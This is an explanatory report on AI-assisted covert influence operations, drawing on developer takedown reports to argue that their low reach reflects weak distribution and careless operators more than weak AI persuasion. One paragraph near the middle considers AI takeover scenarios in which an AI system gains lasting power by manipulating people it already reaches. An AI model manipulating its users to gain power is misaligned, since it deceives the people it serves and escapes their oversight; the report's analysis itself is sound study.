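# What the low reach of AI-assisted influence operations shows about the risk of AI persuasion

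## Influence operations, reach and persuasion

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. States run them, and so do firms that sell the service. Since at least 2024, some operators have used large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The companies that build these models have published takedown reports on the operations they shut out, and the reports mostly describe failure. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covered five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, none of which had gained a meaningfully larger audience through the company's models.

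*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that, in experiments, language models could persuade participants more effectively than human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. Yet similar systems seem to have had little effect when propagandists used them.

Both results can be right because they concern different quantities. Reach is the number of real people outside an operation who saw its content. Persuasive effect is the average change in belief or behaviour among people who saw the content, compared with people who did not.

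The usual definition of an influence operation comes from Ben Nimmo, an investigator who has tracked such campaigns since 2014. His paper for the Brookings Institution, *The Breakout Scale* (2020), includes all efforts to influence public debate and decisions "that rely in part or in whole on covert activity". The activity must be at least partly covert, but the content may be true, and some of the most consequential operations have leaked genuine documents.

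### What a language model does in an operation

Much of what influence operations do with AI is clerical. In 2024, OpenAI described a Russian operation, which it named Bad Grammar, that used its models to debug the code of a Telegram bot and write short political comments in Russian and English. Another, Doppelganger, generated comments in five languages and turned news articles into Facebook posts. Other operations generated names and biographies for fake accounts, or replies to their own posts to make empty threads look active.

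OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how these tasks fit together. After Argentine police arrested Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader, a network of ChatGPT users translated articles about the case from Russian into Argentinian Spanish. The operators posted some of them on Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets, and other users then generated comments to go underneath. In a separate operation, a user who was probably in Russia wrote commentary on African politics, much of which appeared under the byline of "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that Godsin exists. The same user sometimes asked for text without long dashes, which readers now associate with chatbots.

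Operators also use models to write material for internal use. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns. In one of them, users asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across several platforms and had it polish their work reports.

None of the operations in the 2024 account relied on AI alone, and operations still mix AI with human work. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported on a Russian front organisation in Latin America whose published research seems to have come largely from local employees who did not know whom they worked for. The audience of an "AI-assisted" operation may therefore be reading text that a chatbot wrote, human writing that a chatbot translated, or something that no model touched. An operation's poor results are thus only weak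 evidence of how persuasive the model is.

### From production to a changed mind

Content affects politics only after several steps. Someone produces it, and someone distributes it through accounts with followers, adverts, news outlets or chatbots. It then reaches a certain number of people. Some of them pay attention, some of those change their beliefs, and a few of those act differently as a result.

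Language models help at the start of this chain. Nimmo, by 2024 an investigator at OpenAI, said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators produce more content and translate it better, but did not help with their main difficulty, distributing it.

A simple product captures the middle of the chain:

people changed = people exposed × share who pay attention × persuasive effect on them

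Here the last term can stand for the share of attentive people who change their minds and would not otherwise have done so. (To count people who act, multiply once more, by the share of the persuaded who do anything about it.)

Suppose 200 people see a post, a quarter of them read it, and it persuades 4 per cent of its readers. The post has changed two minds. If it were ten times as persuasive, winning over an absurdly high 40 per cent of its readers, it would have changed twenty. No outside observer could tell these two posts apart. With 20 million people exposed, the same two posts would change 200,000 minds and 2 million. When very few people see a post, it changes very few minds however persuasive it is, so an observer can learn almost nothing about its persuasive effect from a tiny result.

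Better polling would not justify the inference either. Suppose a researcher could find all fifty readers of the post and compare their answers to a yes-or-no question with those of fifty similar people who never saw it. If opinion is about evenly split, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, or ten percentage points, so an effect of four points would be too small to distinguish from chance. Measuring an effect of that size takes far more people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a political study with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 issues.

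Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers deliver the message themselves to people who have agreed to take part, so exposure is certain and attention is high. This lets them measure the persuasive effect cleanly, but in a situation that may seldom arise outside experiments. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* leaves open how well its result applies to more complex real-world settings, and its experiment did not test whether the changes in belief lasted. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pools earlier studies, calls for longitudinal research in real-world conditions for much the same reason.

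The terms of the product are not independent. People share content they like, so the quality of a post partly determines how many people see it. Near-zero exposure is therefore some evidence against the content, since a few readers might have shared the posts if they had been gripping. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the posts had any readers to begin with, because an account with no genuine followers has nobody to share its posts, however good they are. The qualities that make people share something can also differ from the qualities that convince them. People may widely share a rude cartoon that changes no votes, and a patient private conversation can change a vote without anyone sharing it.

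Exposure is hard to observe from outside. Analysts often rely on visible engagement, such as likes, replies and shares, which misses everyone who read a post and moved on. Platform totals, by contrast, overstate exposure. News outlets reported that as many as 126 million American Facebook users could have seen posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda outfit in St Petersburg, between 2015 and 2017. Nimmo pointed out that this figure left out the agency's activity on Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, and did not adjust for fake accounts that inflated the traffic or for how often each person saw the posts. He thought the figure showed that the operation was big but could not measure its impact.

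### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo proposed the Breakout Scale to get around these difficulties. He thought that researchers watching a live operation cannot in practice measure changes in sentiment, but can see where its content goes. An analyst using the scale looks for the "insertion point", the community where the operators first planted their material, and then for "breakouts", the moments when people outside the operation carry it somewhere new. The analyst uses these to place the operation in one of six categories.

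A Category One operation stays on one platform and inside the community where it began. In 2017, for example, a covert campaign on Polish Twitter posted 15,000 tweets in a few minutes but failed to catch on, and its traffic fell back to zero within a couple of hours.

An operation falls into Category Two if its content breaks out but stays on one platform, as with the Internet Research Agency's 2019 effort, which was almost entirely confined to Instagram but drew responses from some unaffiliated users there. An operation also qualifies if its operators post content on several platforms and it breaks out on none. Spamouflage, a network that promotes the Chinese government, fits this description because it ran hundreds of accounts across YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and the reactions to its posts came from its own accounts.

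An operation is in Category Three when it has had breakouts on several platforms but the mainstream press has not yet covered it. Few operations stay there for long, because stories that spread this widely tend to attract journalists. Nimmo's examples are the conspiracy theories Pizzagate and QAnon before newspapers wrote about them.

In Category Four, the content reaches traditional media. An Iranian operation did this using a fake website and a false story about Qatar's preparations for the 2022 World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported. Hostile coverage also counts, because it introduces the material to new readers.

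In Category Five, a celebrity or politician also amplifies the message. In September 2016, Donald Trump told a campaign rally that Google was suppressing bad news about Hillary Clinton. Others had invented that theory and fact-checkers had already debunked it, but a long article by the Kremlin outlet Sputnik had brought it to conservative American sites, and probably through them to Trump.

Category Six covers operations that trigger a policy response or other concrete action, or that call for violence. Russian military intelligence reached it in 2016 by hacking the Democratic National Committee and leaking its emails, after which the committee's chair resigned.

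A rating describes an operation at one moment and can later rise or fall. The Internet Research Agency had little organic breakout in 2014, reached Category Six in 2016, and had no organic breakout by late 2018.

The scale measures only where content travels, not how many people it reaches or whether it persuades them. Nimmo mentions a pro-Trump clickbait network, run from Ukraine, that reporters called massive because of its engagement totals. He placed it low on the scale because it had stayed on Facebook within one large community. He also warned that breakout "does not necessarily equate to actual impact", since a politician might repeat an operation's message in a debate and see it rejected.

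In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston, and its invitation to one of them encouraged people to bring firearms. That call put the operation in Category Six, the highest on the Breakout Scale. But fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters came, along with about sixty counter-protesters, and nobody was hurt.

A high rating is decent evidence that the first term in the product above has grown, but it doesn't show whether the other two have. OpenAI has used the scale in its takedown reports since 2024, when it placed none of its five operations above Category Two. By October 2026 it had placed one, a Russian operation, in Category Five. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes that operation as having prompted public comment by politicians in several countries. The rise in ratings reflects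 a real change in distribution.

The scale also suits campaigns that aim for wide exposure better than those that don't. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it fails for operations that never needed such exposure. Its example is an influence-for-hire service that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disrupted and reported on in April 2025. Anthropic itself wanted additional frameworks for operations that work by building relationships and joining communities. An operator who spent a year befriending forty local officials would score very low, but might have had a lot of influence.

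### Three explanations for low reach

According to the weak-persuasion explanation, the operations reached few people because AI-written content does not move readers much, so they did not pass it on. Defenders of this explanation have to account for the experiments that found such content persuasive, presumably by saying that the effects fade within days or disappear once a message has to compete with everything else on a screen. If this explanation is right, even a thousandfold increase in an operation's exposure would hardly shift opinion.

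According to the weak-distribution explanation, hardly anyone saw the content, whatever its quality, because it came from new accounts that nobody followed. If so, the same text published by an outlet with a real readership should persuade more people, roughly in proportion to how many see it. The rate should be close to what experiments find, but lower because ordinary readers pay less attention.

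Propaganda often went unseen before operators had capable language models. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Nimmo recalled a Russian operation called Secondary Infektion, which posted hundreds of items across hundreds of platforms between 2014 and 2019, apparently without any real person seeing them. The low reach of AI-assisted propaganda therefore need not mean that the AI is ineffective, though the same history also fits the view that nearly all propaganda is weak.

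The weak-operator explanation is that the people in charge were careless or wanted something other than influence, and there is evidence of both. Operators in the 2024 cases published the models' refusal messages on their own websites and social media accounts. In the Argentine case, instructions to one contractor required twenty posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates, and OpenAI judged that the activity seemed designed more to look like engagement than to win any. According to CNA, Iranian operators whom OpenAI caught in 2026 used a deceptive calculation in their internal reports to measure their impact on social media. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents for which they could take credit. Operators who work mainly to produce good reports have little reason to care whether they change anyone's mind.

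If this explanation is right, better distribution would help such operators only a little, because they would still post the same careless material. A more competent team with the same model would do much better. That team would probably also have found an audience by itself, since getting distribution is a large part of what a good operator does. This makes it hard in practice to tell weak operators from weak distribution. All three explanations could be partly true, and their relative importance may differ between operations.

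In some scenarios of AI takeover, an AI system gains lasting power mainly by manipulating people. The low reach of AI-assisted influence operations is evidence against these scenarios only to the extent that weak persuasion caused it. An AI system that millions of people already consult would start with an audience, and it would not necessarily be careless or work to quotas as the operators did.

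## What developers and platforms reported about reach

Since May 2024, OpenAI has published detailed case studies of influence operations that used its models. In most of them, it describes what the operators asked the models for, reports the followers, views and reactions that its investigators could find, and places the operation on the Breakout Scale. The table gives its findings. "Upper" and "lower" mean that OpenAI put an operation near the top or bottom of its category.

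| Operation and date of report | Origin | Use of AI | Reach that investigators saw | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar (May 2024) | Russia | Code for a Telegram bot, short comments | Very few likes or replies | 1 |
| Doppelganger (May 2024) | Russia | Comments, translations, articles | 5–10 upvotes per 9GAG post, against 15–200 downvotes | 2 |
| Spamouflage (May 2024) | China | Comments, articles, code, research | No post or account with many real reactions or followers | 2 |
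| IUVM (May 2024) | Iran | Articles, headlines, website tags | 10, 76 and 274 followers on three social media accounts | 2 |
| Zero Zeno (May 2024) | Israel (commercial firm) | Articles, comments, fake biographies | Little or no engagement except from its own accounts | 2 |
| Russian "troll" hoax (October 2024) | Probably United States | Argumentative replies, but not the post that spread | Thousands of reposts of tweets about it | Upper 3 |
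| Stop News (October 2024) | Russia | Articles, comments, images | 2,100 followers on Facebook and Instagram | 3, later cut to 2 |
| A2Z (October 2024) | United States | Fake personas, replies in many languages | At most 222 followers on any X account found | Upper 2 |
| STORM-2035 (October 2024) | Iran | Articles, comments | Few or no reactions to most posts | Lower 2 |
| Rwandan election network (October 2024) | Rwanda | Thousands of partisan tweets | Single-digit reactions at most | Possibly 2 |
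| Corrupt Comment (October 2024) | Not stated | Comments attacking Alexei Navalny's foundation | No followers for most accounts | 1 |
| Sneer Review (June 2025) | Probably China | Posts, comments, staff reviews | 25,000 likes on two TikTok videos, perhaps largely fake | Lower 3 if genuine |
| High Five (June 2025) | Philippines (marketing firm) | Bulk comments, sales pitches | 6,000–12,000 followers on each of five TikTok channels | 2 |
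| VAGue Focus (June 2025) | Probably China | Posts, biographies, translated messages | One account with 17,000 followers, probably hijacked | Lower 2 |
| Helgoland Bite (June 2025) | Apparently Russia | German posts and articles | 1,755 subscribers on Telegram, 27,000 followers on X | Upper 2 |
| Uncle Spam (June 2025) | China | Posts for both sides of US disputes, logos | Few or no likes on most posts | 2 |
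| STORM-2035, returned (June 2025) | Probably Iran | Batches of tweets | 150–350 views per tweet, no likes | 1 |
| Stop News, returned (October 2025) | Russia | Articles, video scripts | 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos | 2 |
| Nine—emdash Line (October 2025) | Probably China | Posts, advice on gaining followers | Little or no engagement with most posts | 2 |
| Data Center Bandwagon (June 2026) | Probably China | Comments, edited images, work reports | No evidence of meaningful breakout | None given |
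| Tech and Tariffs (June 2026) | Probably China | Comments, cartoons | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| International Burke Institute (August 2026) | Russia | Posts promoting a supposed expert institute | Generally 10,000–20,000 followers per Telegram channel | Lower 3 |
| Fake think-tank with real employees (2026) | Russia | Among other things, finding incidents to take credit for | Public comment by politicians in several countries | 5 |

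### May 2024: five operations

OpenAI worded its first finding narrowly. In the company's full report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), Nimmo wrote that the five campaigns "do not appear to have meaningfully increased their audience engagement or reach" by using its models. The finding concerns what AI added to the operations, as far as investigators could see by that May, and not whether readers found the text convincing. Nimmo also warned that the operations might still spread further, especially if journalists, influencers or politicians unwittingly amplified them.

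Bad Grammar was a Russian operation on Telegram, a messaging app with public channels. Its operators generated replies to particular posts and published them through at least a dozen accounts. In English they posed as Americans from both sides of politics, and sometimes had two of these characters take opposite positions under the same post. One of the channels they replied to most often supposedly belonged to a conservative American veteran, but Meta had traced it to Iran.

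Very few of the comments got a like or a reply, and the comments were usually a minority of the replies to any post. The operators also seem to have used the model to write private messages to someone who, judging by the texts, was a cryptocurrency scammer. Quartz quoted one of the refusals the operators posted, in which the model began "As an AI language model, I am here to assist" and then explained that it could not take on the role of a 57-year-old.

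Doppelganger was a larger effort that used four groups of ChatGPT accounts for different jobs. One group wrote comments for X and for 9GAG, a site for sharing jokes and memes. Each time the operators posted a meme or video on 9GAG, three to five other accounts replied, usually with "hahaha" or "lol". Most of these accounts were created on the same day, and other users often called them bots. The operators once attached a generated comment about Ukraine to a collage of news footage from Gaza and posted it in the channel for motor vehicles, where it received 11 upvotes and 93 downvotes.

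Those downvotes show that some real people saw Doppelganger's posts and disliked them, which the weak-distribution explanation can't account for alone. But those people were reacting to the wrong video in the wrong channel with fake approval underneath, so their dislike fits the weak-operator explanation at least as well as the weak-persuasion one.

On X, typical Doppelganger posts had about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, which OpenAI took as a sign of fake amplification. The operators also restricted their websites to visitors from the target country, but they apparently made a mistake, because some of the English, German and Polish articles could be opened only from a French internet address.

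The other operations did no better. IUVM published an article whose website tags included a reply from the model. Zero Zeno's operators gave several accounts the same profile picture and sometimes had them answer the same post. They also replied to a post about Donald Trump's taste in music with a comment about Qatar buying up America. Their YouTube channel for Canada had one video, with no views. For some Spamouflage posts, the only views came from OpenAI's investigators.

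Meta had recently reached a similar conclusion about inauthentic activity on its platforms, according to The Record's *OpenAI models used in nation-state influence campaigns, company says*.

### October 2024: elections and a hoax

More than two billion people in 50 countries were due to vote in 2024. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations*, published that October, reported that the company had disrupted four networks that posted at least some content about elections, in places including the United States, the European Union, India and Rwanda. OpenAI placed all four in Category 2 and wrote that it had "not observed any cases of election-related influence operations attracting viral engagement" or building lasting audiences through its models. Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024) described the apparent impact as modest. The American presidential election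 was still four weeks away, so the finding does not cover the end of that campaign.

In August, Microsoft exposed some of the websites run by STORM-2035, the Iranian operation among these four. OpenAI followed that lead to a set of ChatGPT accounts and found that the same people were also posting on X and Instagram. Meta then connected the Instagram account to an earlier Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland. The operators wrote articles of 700 to 900 words for five websites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative, and OpenAI found no sign that people were sharing them on social media. One user asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure proved that Iranian operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones, but OpenAI did not find that article online.

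The Rwandan network shows how hard it can be to attribute reach. Its accounts praised the ruling Rwandan Patriotic Front before the country's elections, some of them posting hundreds of tweets an hour. No tweet that OpenAI found got more than single-digit likes, replies or shares. Yet the network's hashtags sometimes appeared among the top ten trends in Rwanda, where they could have reached people who followed none of its accounts. The party's official account, with over 300,000 followers, repeatedly used one of the same hashtags. OpenAI concluded that open-source research could not determine how much the generated tweets had contributed to the trending.

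A2Z came closer to reaching an audience. Its operators mainly praised the government of Azerbaijan, and they used AI at almost every stage, from inventing personas to reading posts and drafting replies in many languages. Investigators matched about 150 accounts on X and Facebook to the operation. The most popular Facebook post they found had 36 reactions, and typical posts on X had fewer than ten. But some accounts held short conversations with real people, who sometimes contradicted them. OpenAI rated the operation near the top of Category 2.

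OpenAI began investigating Stop News after reading Meta's threat report for the second quarter of 2024. The operators, who appeared to work for a Russian marketing company, ran websites that posed as news outlets in Britain and Africa. They illustrated many posts with bright cartoon-style images, but these attracted few views. The operation still reached Category 3 because a Yorkshire church, a Welsh school and an association of chambers of commerce in California had apparently announced "information partnerships" with it on their own websites. OpenAI took these as evidence that real people were dealing with the operation.

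VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the partners' websites to add the announcements without the administrators' knowledge. In October 2025 OpenAI lowered the original rating to Category 2.

The case that spread furthest in the October 2024 report was a hoax about AI. On 18 June 2024, an account on X posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll whose credits for OpenAI's GPT-4o had run out. The message included an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration. OpenAI found that its models could not have produced the post, which someone had apparently written by hand. The post contained invalid code and got the model's name wrong. Whoever ran the account probably lived in the United States and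 had earlier used ChatGPT to start arguments on subjects from motorcycles to whether the world is flat.

According to a screenshot, the original post had five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Tweets about it spread at least a thousand times further, and journalists began to ask OpenAI about it. OpenAI put the hoax at the upper end of Category 3 and said it appealed to people partly because they already believed Russian trolls were laughably inept. Strangers spread the hoax because they enjoyed the joke. This is evidence that content can sometimes overcome a weak start, but it is a single case, and the hoax matched what its audience already thought.

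### 2025: larger numbers, less certain ones

OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (February 2025) describes a probably Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write short comments in English and long news articles in Spanish. Real news sites in Latin America published the articles, in some cases as sponsored content, as Axios reported. Nimmo told reporters that, as far as OpenAI knew, this was the first Chinese operation caught translating long articles into Spanish and publishing them in the region. News sites already have readers, so operators who pay for space on them can skip the slow work of building up fake accounts.

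OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered six influence operations. Some had figures that would have looked impressive a year earlier, but the operators had obviously faked part of those figures.

Sneer Review is the clearest example. Its operators, probably in China, posted a TikTok video that falsely accused the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film. They generated 220 comments for the video, and TikTok displayed 199, so most of the visible discussion was probably their own. The main account's tweets typically had about 10,000 views each. A video on Facebook had over 1,000 likes but only 21 shares and no comments, which looked inauthentic. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category 3, assuming the figures from X and TikTok were real, and said that it would lower the rating if evidence showed otherwise. The operators had also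 asked ChatGPT to write an internal performance review describing how they set up and ran the operation.

In High Five, an operation focused on domestic politics in the Philippines, the Philippine marketing company Comm&Sense Inc used ChatGPT to write bulk comments that praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr or attacked Vice-President Sara Duterte. Videos on its five TikTok channels received from under 100 to over a million views. Dozens of empty accounts commented on them, perhaps to make them look popular, and OpenAI advised caution about all these figures. On Facebook, the operators wanted to flood the comment sections of news outlets. They generated several hundred comments for a post that received some 23,000, or a few per cent at most.

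OpenAI rated only the public posts of VAGue Focus, at the lower end of Category 2, because it lacked the evidence to assess what the operation's private approaches had achieved. The operators posed as journalists and consultants, and their translated messages offered $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy, as well as money for classified documents.

Other operations in the June report drew little response. Uncle Spam's operators argued both for and against American tariffs, and some of their accounts had thousands of followers, who rarely liked or shared anything. STORM-2035 had returned, this time only on X, where its tweets attracted a few hundred views and no other engagement. Helgoland Bite was a German-language operation that supported the Alternative für Deutschland party, and a pro-Russian website regularly republished its Telegram posts word for word. That site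 belonged to a known Russian influence network, so the reposting was more likely co-operation than breakout.

By then Google and Anthropic were also publishing threat reports, and OpenAI later linked the influence-for-hire service that Anthropic had disrupted to the people behind A2Z. After OpenAI banned the operators in June 2024, some A2Z accounts on X and Facebook stopped posting for weeks. A few resumed in late August with posts that seemed to come from another company's model. The ban evidently delayed the operators but did not stop them, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have seen all of their work in its own records.

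OpenAI's October report, also called *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), described the return of Stop News. Its operators used ChatGPT to write scripts for short news videos and to generate prompts, which they seem to have used in other companies' video tools. The result was an artificial newsreader who praised Russia's role in Africa. The TikTok and YouTube channels had about 1,900 followers each, and the YouTube channel averaged 5,100 views per video. The most popular TikTok video had 63,300 views and the least popular had 87. Stop News's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

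OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them. After discounting the partnerships, it now placed the operation in Category 2, the same rating that Zero Zeno had received with its unwatched video. On this scale, a few real people sharing something can count for more than a quarter of a million views on one channel.

Nine—emdash Line is OpenAI's name for a probably Chinese operation that targeted the Philippines, Vietnam and Hong Kong. Its operators asked ChatGPT how to start a TikTok challenge and which music to use. Most of their posts got no response except from their own accounts. Part of the network kept posting on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts, and Philstar, a Philippine news site, discovered it independently.

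### 2026: the low-reach cases continue

In 2026, OpenAI gave a Category 5 rating to the fake think-tank in the table's last row, but other operations that year did about as badly as those of 2024. In June, OpenAI described two Chinese campaigns about American technology policy and found that neither had gained much genuine engagement.

The operators of the influence campaign Data Center Bandwagon probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans on X, they claimed that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills, and posted their comments beside links to genuine news reports about the power market. They also had ChatGPT polish a work report that set out a more ambitious plan for Facebook, with lifelike personas, paid adverts, backup accounts and repeated tests of which topics worked. The operators therefore understood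 that they had a distribution problem, but OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread to any meaningful extent.

The Tech and Tariffs campaign produced comments and cartoons criticising American trade policy. A cluster of accounts that OpenAI thought belonged to the same network also falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) rates the operation Category 1, with little or no visible engagement for most posts and no sign that any genuine account with a large following had repeated the data claim. OpenAI was the target of that claim, so it is not a neutral judge. But the accounts that spread the claim were new and had few or no followers, and X had apparently suspended all the ones OpenAI checked.

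OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a more elaborate campaign. The operators promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel and claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Investigators checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. Some carried the wrong author's name, including an article on migration that appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The institute also published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's models had produced none of this material. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts that linked to the site, and told it to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian.

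The official accounts had few subscribers, and their typical posts had few views. OpenAI described the audiences as relatively small but placed the operation at the lower end of Category 3, noting that its Telegram channels had attracted more followers. ChatGPT wrote posts for one of those channels, a German one called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck). For the others, OpenAI mentioned only logos and summaries that an operator had requested in Russian, so most of the followers who contributed to the higher rating may not have read anything the model wrote.

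## Comparisons inside the reports, where similar content met different audiences

Comparing one operation with another can't separate the effects of content and distribution, because the operators, subjects and audiences all differ. Several cases that OpenAI published in 2026 allow a closer comparison. In each, the same people used the same model to produce material for different audiences, and some of that material spread much further than the rest. Carelessness by the operators can't easily explain the gap, because it would have affected all of the material.

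The scams and influence operations in OpenAI's February 2026 report, which covered the Argentine and African operations, all used AI-generated content but had very different results. In the report, OpenAI judged that AI use was not the decisive factor and that engagement probably depended more on other things, notably how popular the posting accounts were.

### One prompt, six accounts

The best evidence for that view comes from an operation that OpenAI named Fish Food. The name refers to Rybar ("fisherman" in Russian), a network on Telegram and X whose main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. People linked to the network used ChatGPT to write posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some of these appeared under Rybar's name, and others on accounts that did not disclose a link to it and seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world. OpenAI could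 not establish how the text got from the ChatGPT user to those accounts.

A user once generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts were more likely than AI authorship to have determined the number of views.

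Dividing views by followers gives a rough test of that conclusion:

large account: 150,000 / 600,000 ≈ 0.25 views per follower

small account: 57 / 827 ≈ 0.07 views per follower

The first tweet had about 2,600 times as many views as the second, and its account had about 725 times as many followers. Followers therefore account for most of the gap, but the first tweet still had about 3.6 times as many views per follower. At the first tweet's rate, the second would have had about 207 views. The wording may explain the remaining difference, but so may the time of posting, X's ranking of posts or a few reposts.

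Better wording could have helped the small account only to a limited extent. If each of its 827 followers had seen the tweet once, the tweet would still have had less than a hundredth of the large account's views. It could have closed the gap only if strangers had shared it, as they did with the Russian-troll hoax in 2024.

Six tweets are a small sample, and comparing the highest with the lowest exaggerates the gap between typical accounts. OpenAI counted the followers on 26 January 2026, so the accounts may have had more or fewer when they posted, and some of the followers may not have been real. The tweets also differed in wording, so if the operators gave the best one to the biggest account, part of the apparent effect of followers is due to content.

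Even a larger sample would not show how much better content would have helped. The tweets came from one prompt, so their quality was probably much the same, and differences in their reach probably reflect the accounts that posted them. To measure the effect of quality, someone would have to post weak and strong tweets from the same account, and Fish Food offers no such comparison. It also doesn't measure persuasion. Many of the large account's followers presumably liked its politics already, so a tweet that 150,000 of them saw may have changed very few minds.

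Rybar's plans for making money suggest that its members also thought about distribution. The main ChatGPT user asked for an English translation of a list of services for unnamed clients, which included running X and Telegram accounts, placing paid articles in French-language media and supplying a network of accounts to amplify messages. Other documents proposed election interference in Africa, with local agents and large public events, and the most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign of the proposed activity on the ground and no mainstream news outlet that had picked up Fish Food's content. It placed the operation at the top of Category 3.

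### Ignored comments and published articles

Two other operations in the February report used ChatGPT both for social media and for articles in news outlets. One of them, Trolling Stone, defended the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev in Argentina. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and a typical post got fewer than ten reactions. But regional news outlets in Argentina appear to have published some of its articles, so OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 4. OpenAI could not confirm how the outlets came to accept the articles.

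The operation's name comes from its campaign against *Rolling Stone Argentina*, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". Its accounts commented about the case under the magazine's posts about music, which gave the operators a real audience they had not had to build. Under a post about the singer on the magazine's cover, one user replied "eh????". The comments had nothing to do with what readers had come for, and reaching an audience was clearly not enough here.

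No Bell was the operation behind the fictitious Dr Manuel Godsin. One of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and three newer pages had almost none. Godsin's byline, however, appeared on 53 articles online, including one in South Africa's *Sunday Independent*. OpenAI again rated the operation at the low end of Category 4.

The articles may have been better than the Facebook posts. The ChatGPT user received edits and detailed feedback in Russian on some of them, apparently from a manager. But a Ghanaian news site published one article that was garbled because someone had stripped out its long dashes to hide its origin.

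The Breakout Scale does not count readers, so Fish Food got a lower category than Trolling Stone even though a Fish Food tweet had over 150,000 views. Trolling Stone's articles may have had a few hundred readers or many thousands. Trolling Stone and No Bell are therefore weaker evidence about audience size than their ratings suggest.

A Chinese campaign in the same report shows that a large staff helps little without an audience. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described "cyber special operations" that seemed to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the operators apparently went ahead without it. None of their videos that OpenAI found on YouTube had more than four views. Their most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing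 site, had 108 views. The user said platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

OpenAI described a sharper contrast between channels on 8 October 2026, when it exposed an operation it called Bogus Bylines. The users appeared to be in Iran. According to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*, OpenAI could not tell whether they had any tie to the Iranian government, and thought they behaved like a firm working for hire. They used ChatGPT for both comments and articles about the war between the United States and Iran.

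The comments, in English and Persian, did as badly as those of 2024. CNA reported that they typically drew single- or double-digit likes, views and replies, many of them from the operation's own accounts. For the articles, the operators invented seven Western journalists and placed almost 100 pieces in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*.

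Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* reports that the operators gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked it to check the text against a publication's submission rules. After approving its edits, they asked it for an email to the editor. One article reached a local newspaper, the *Port St. Joe Star*, through PeaceVoice. The publisher did not check who the writer was because the paper had worked with PeaceVoice for years.

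Some outlets then promoted the articles on their own social media accounts. The London-based Middle East Monitor, which has nearly two million Facebook followers, published at least 21 of them under four false names, according to NBC News and KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. Far fewer people may have read any of those 21 articles. The outlet later took them down, according to VOA's *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles*. One of the invented journalists was published without fooling an editor, by posting in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication.

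Bogus Bylines is a weaker comparison than Fish Food because the content differed along with the channel. A long article can make a case that a comment can't, and the operators probably put more work into the articles. Still, the result is what the weak-distribution explanation predicts. Using the same model and pushing the same political line, the operators reached almost no one through accounts without followers but got articles into outlets that already had readers.

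### Whether AI won the editors over

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thinks AI deserves some of the credit. He told reporters that it was more than a shortcut for the Iranian operators, because it gave them language that read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. KJZZ quoted him as saying that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to do this a few years ago. Jessica Brandt, who led the American government's centre on foreign influence until 2025, told CNN that AI could help foreign actors hide their involvement and move their messages through legitimate channels.

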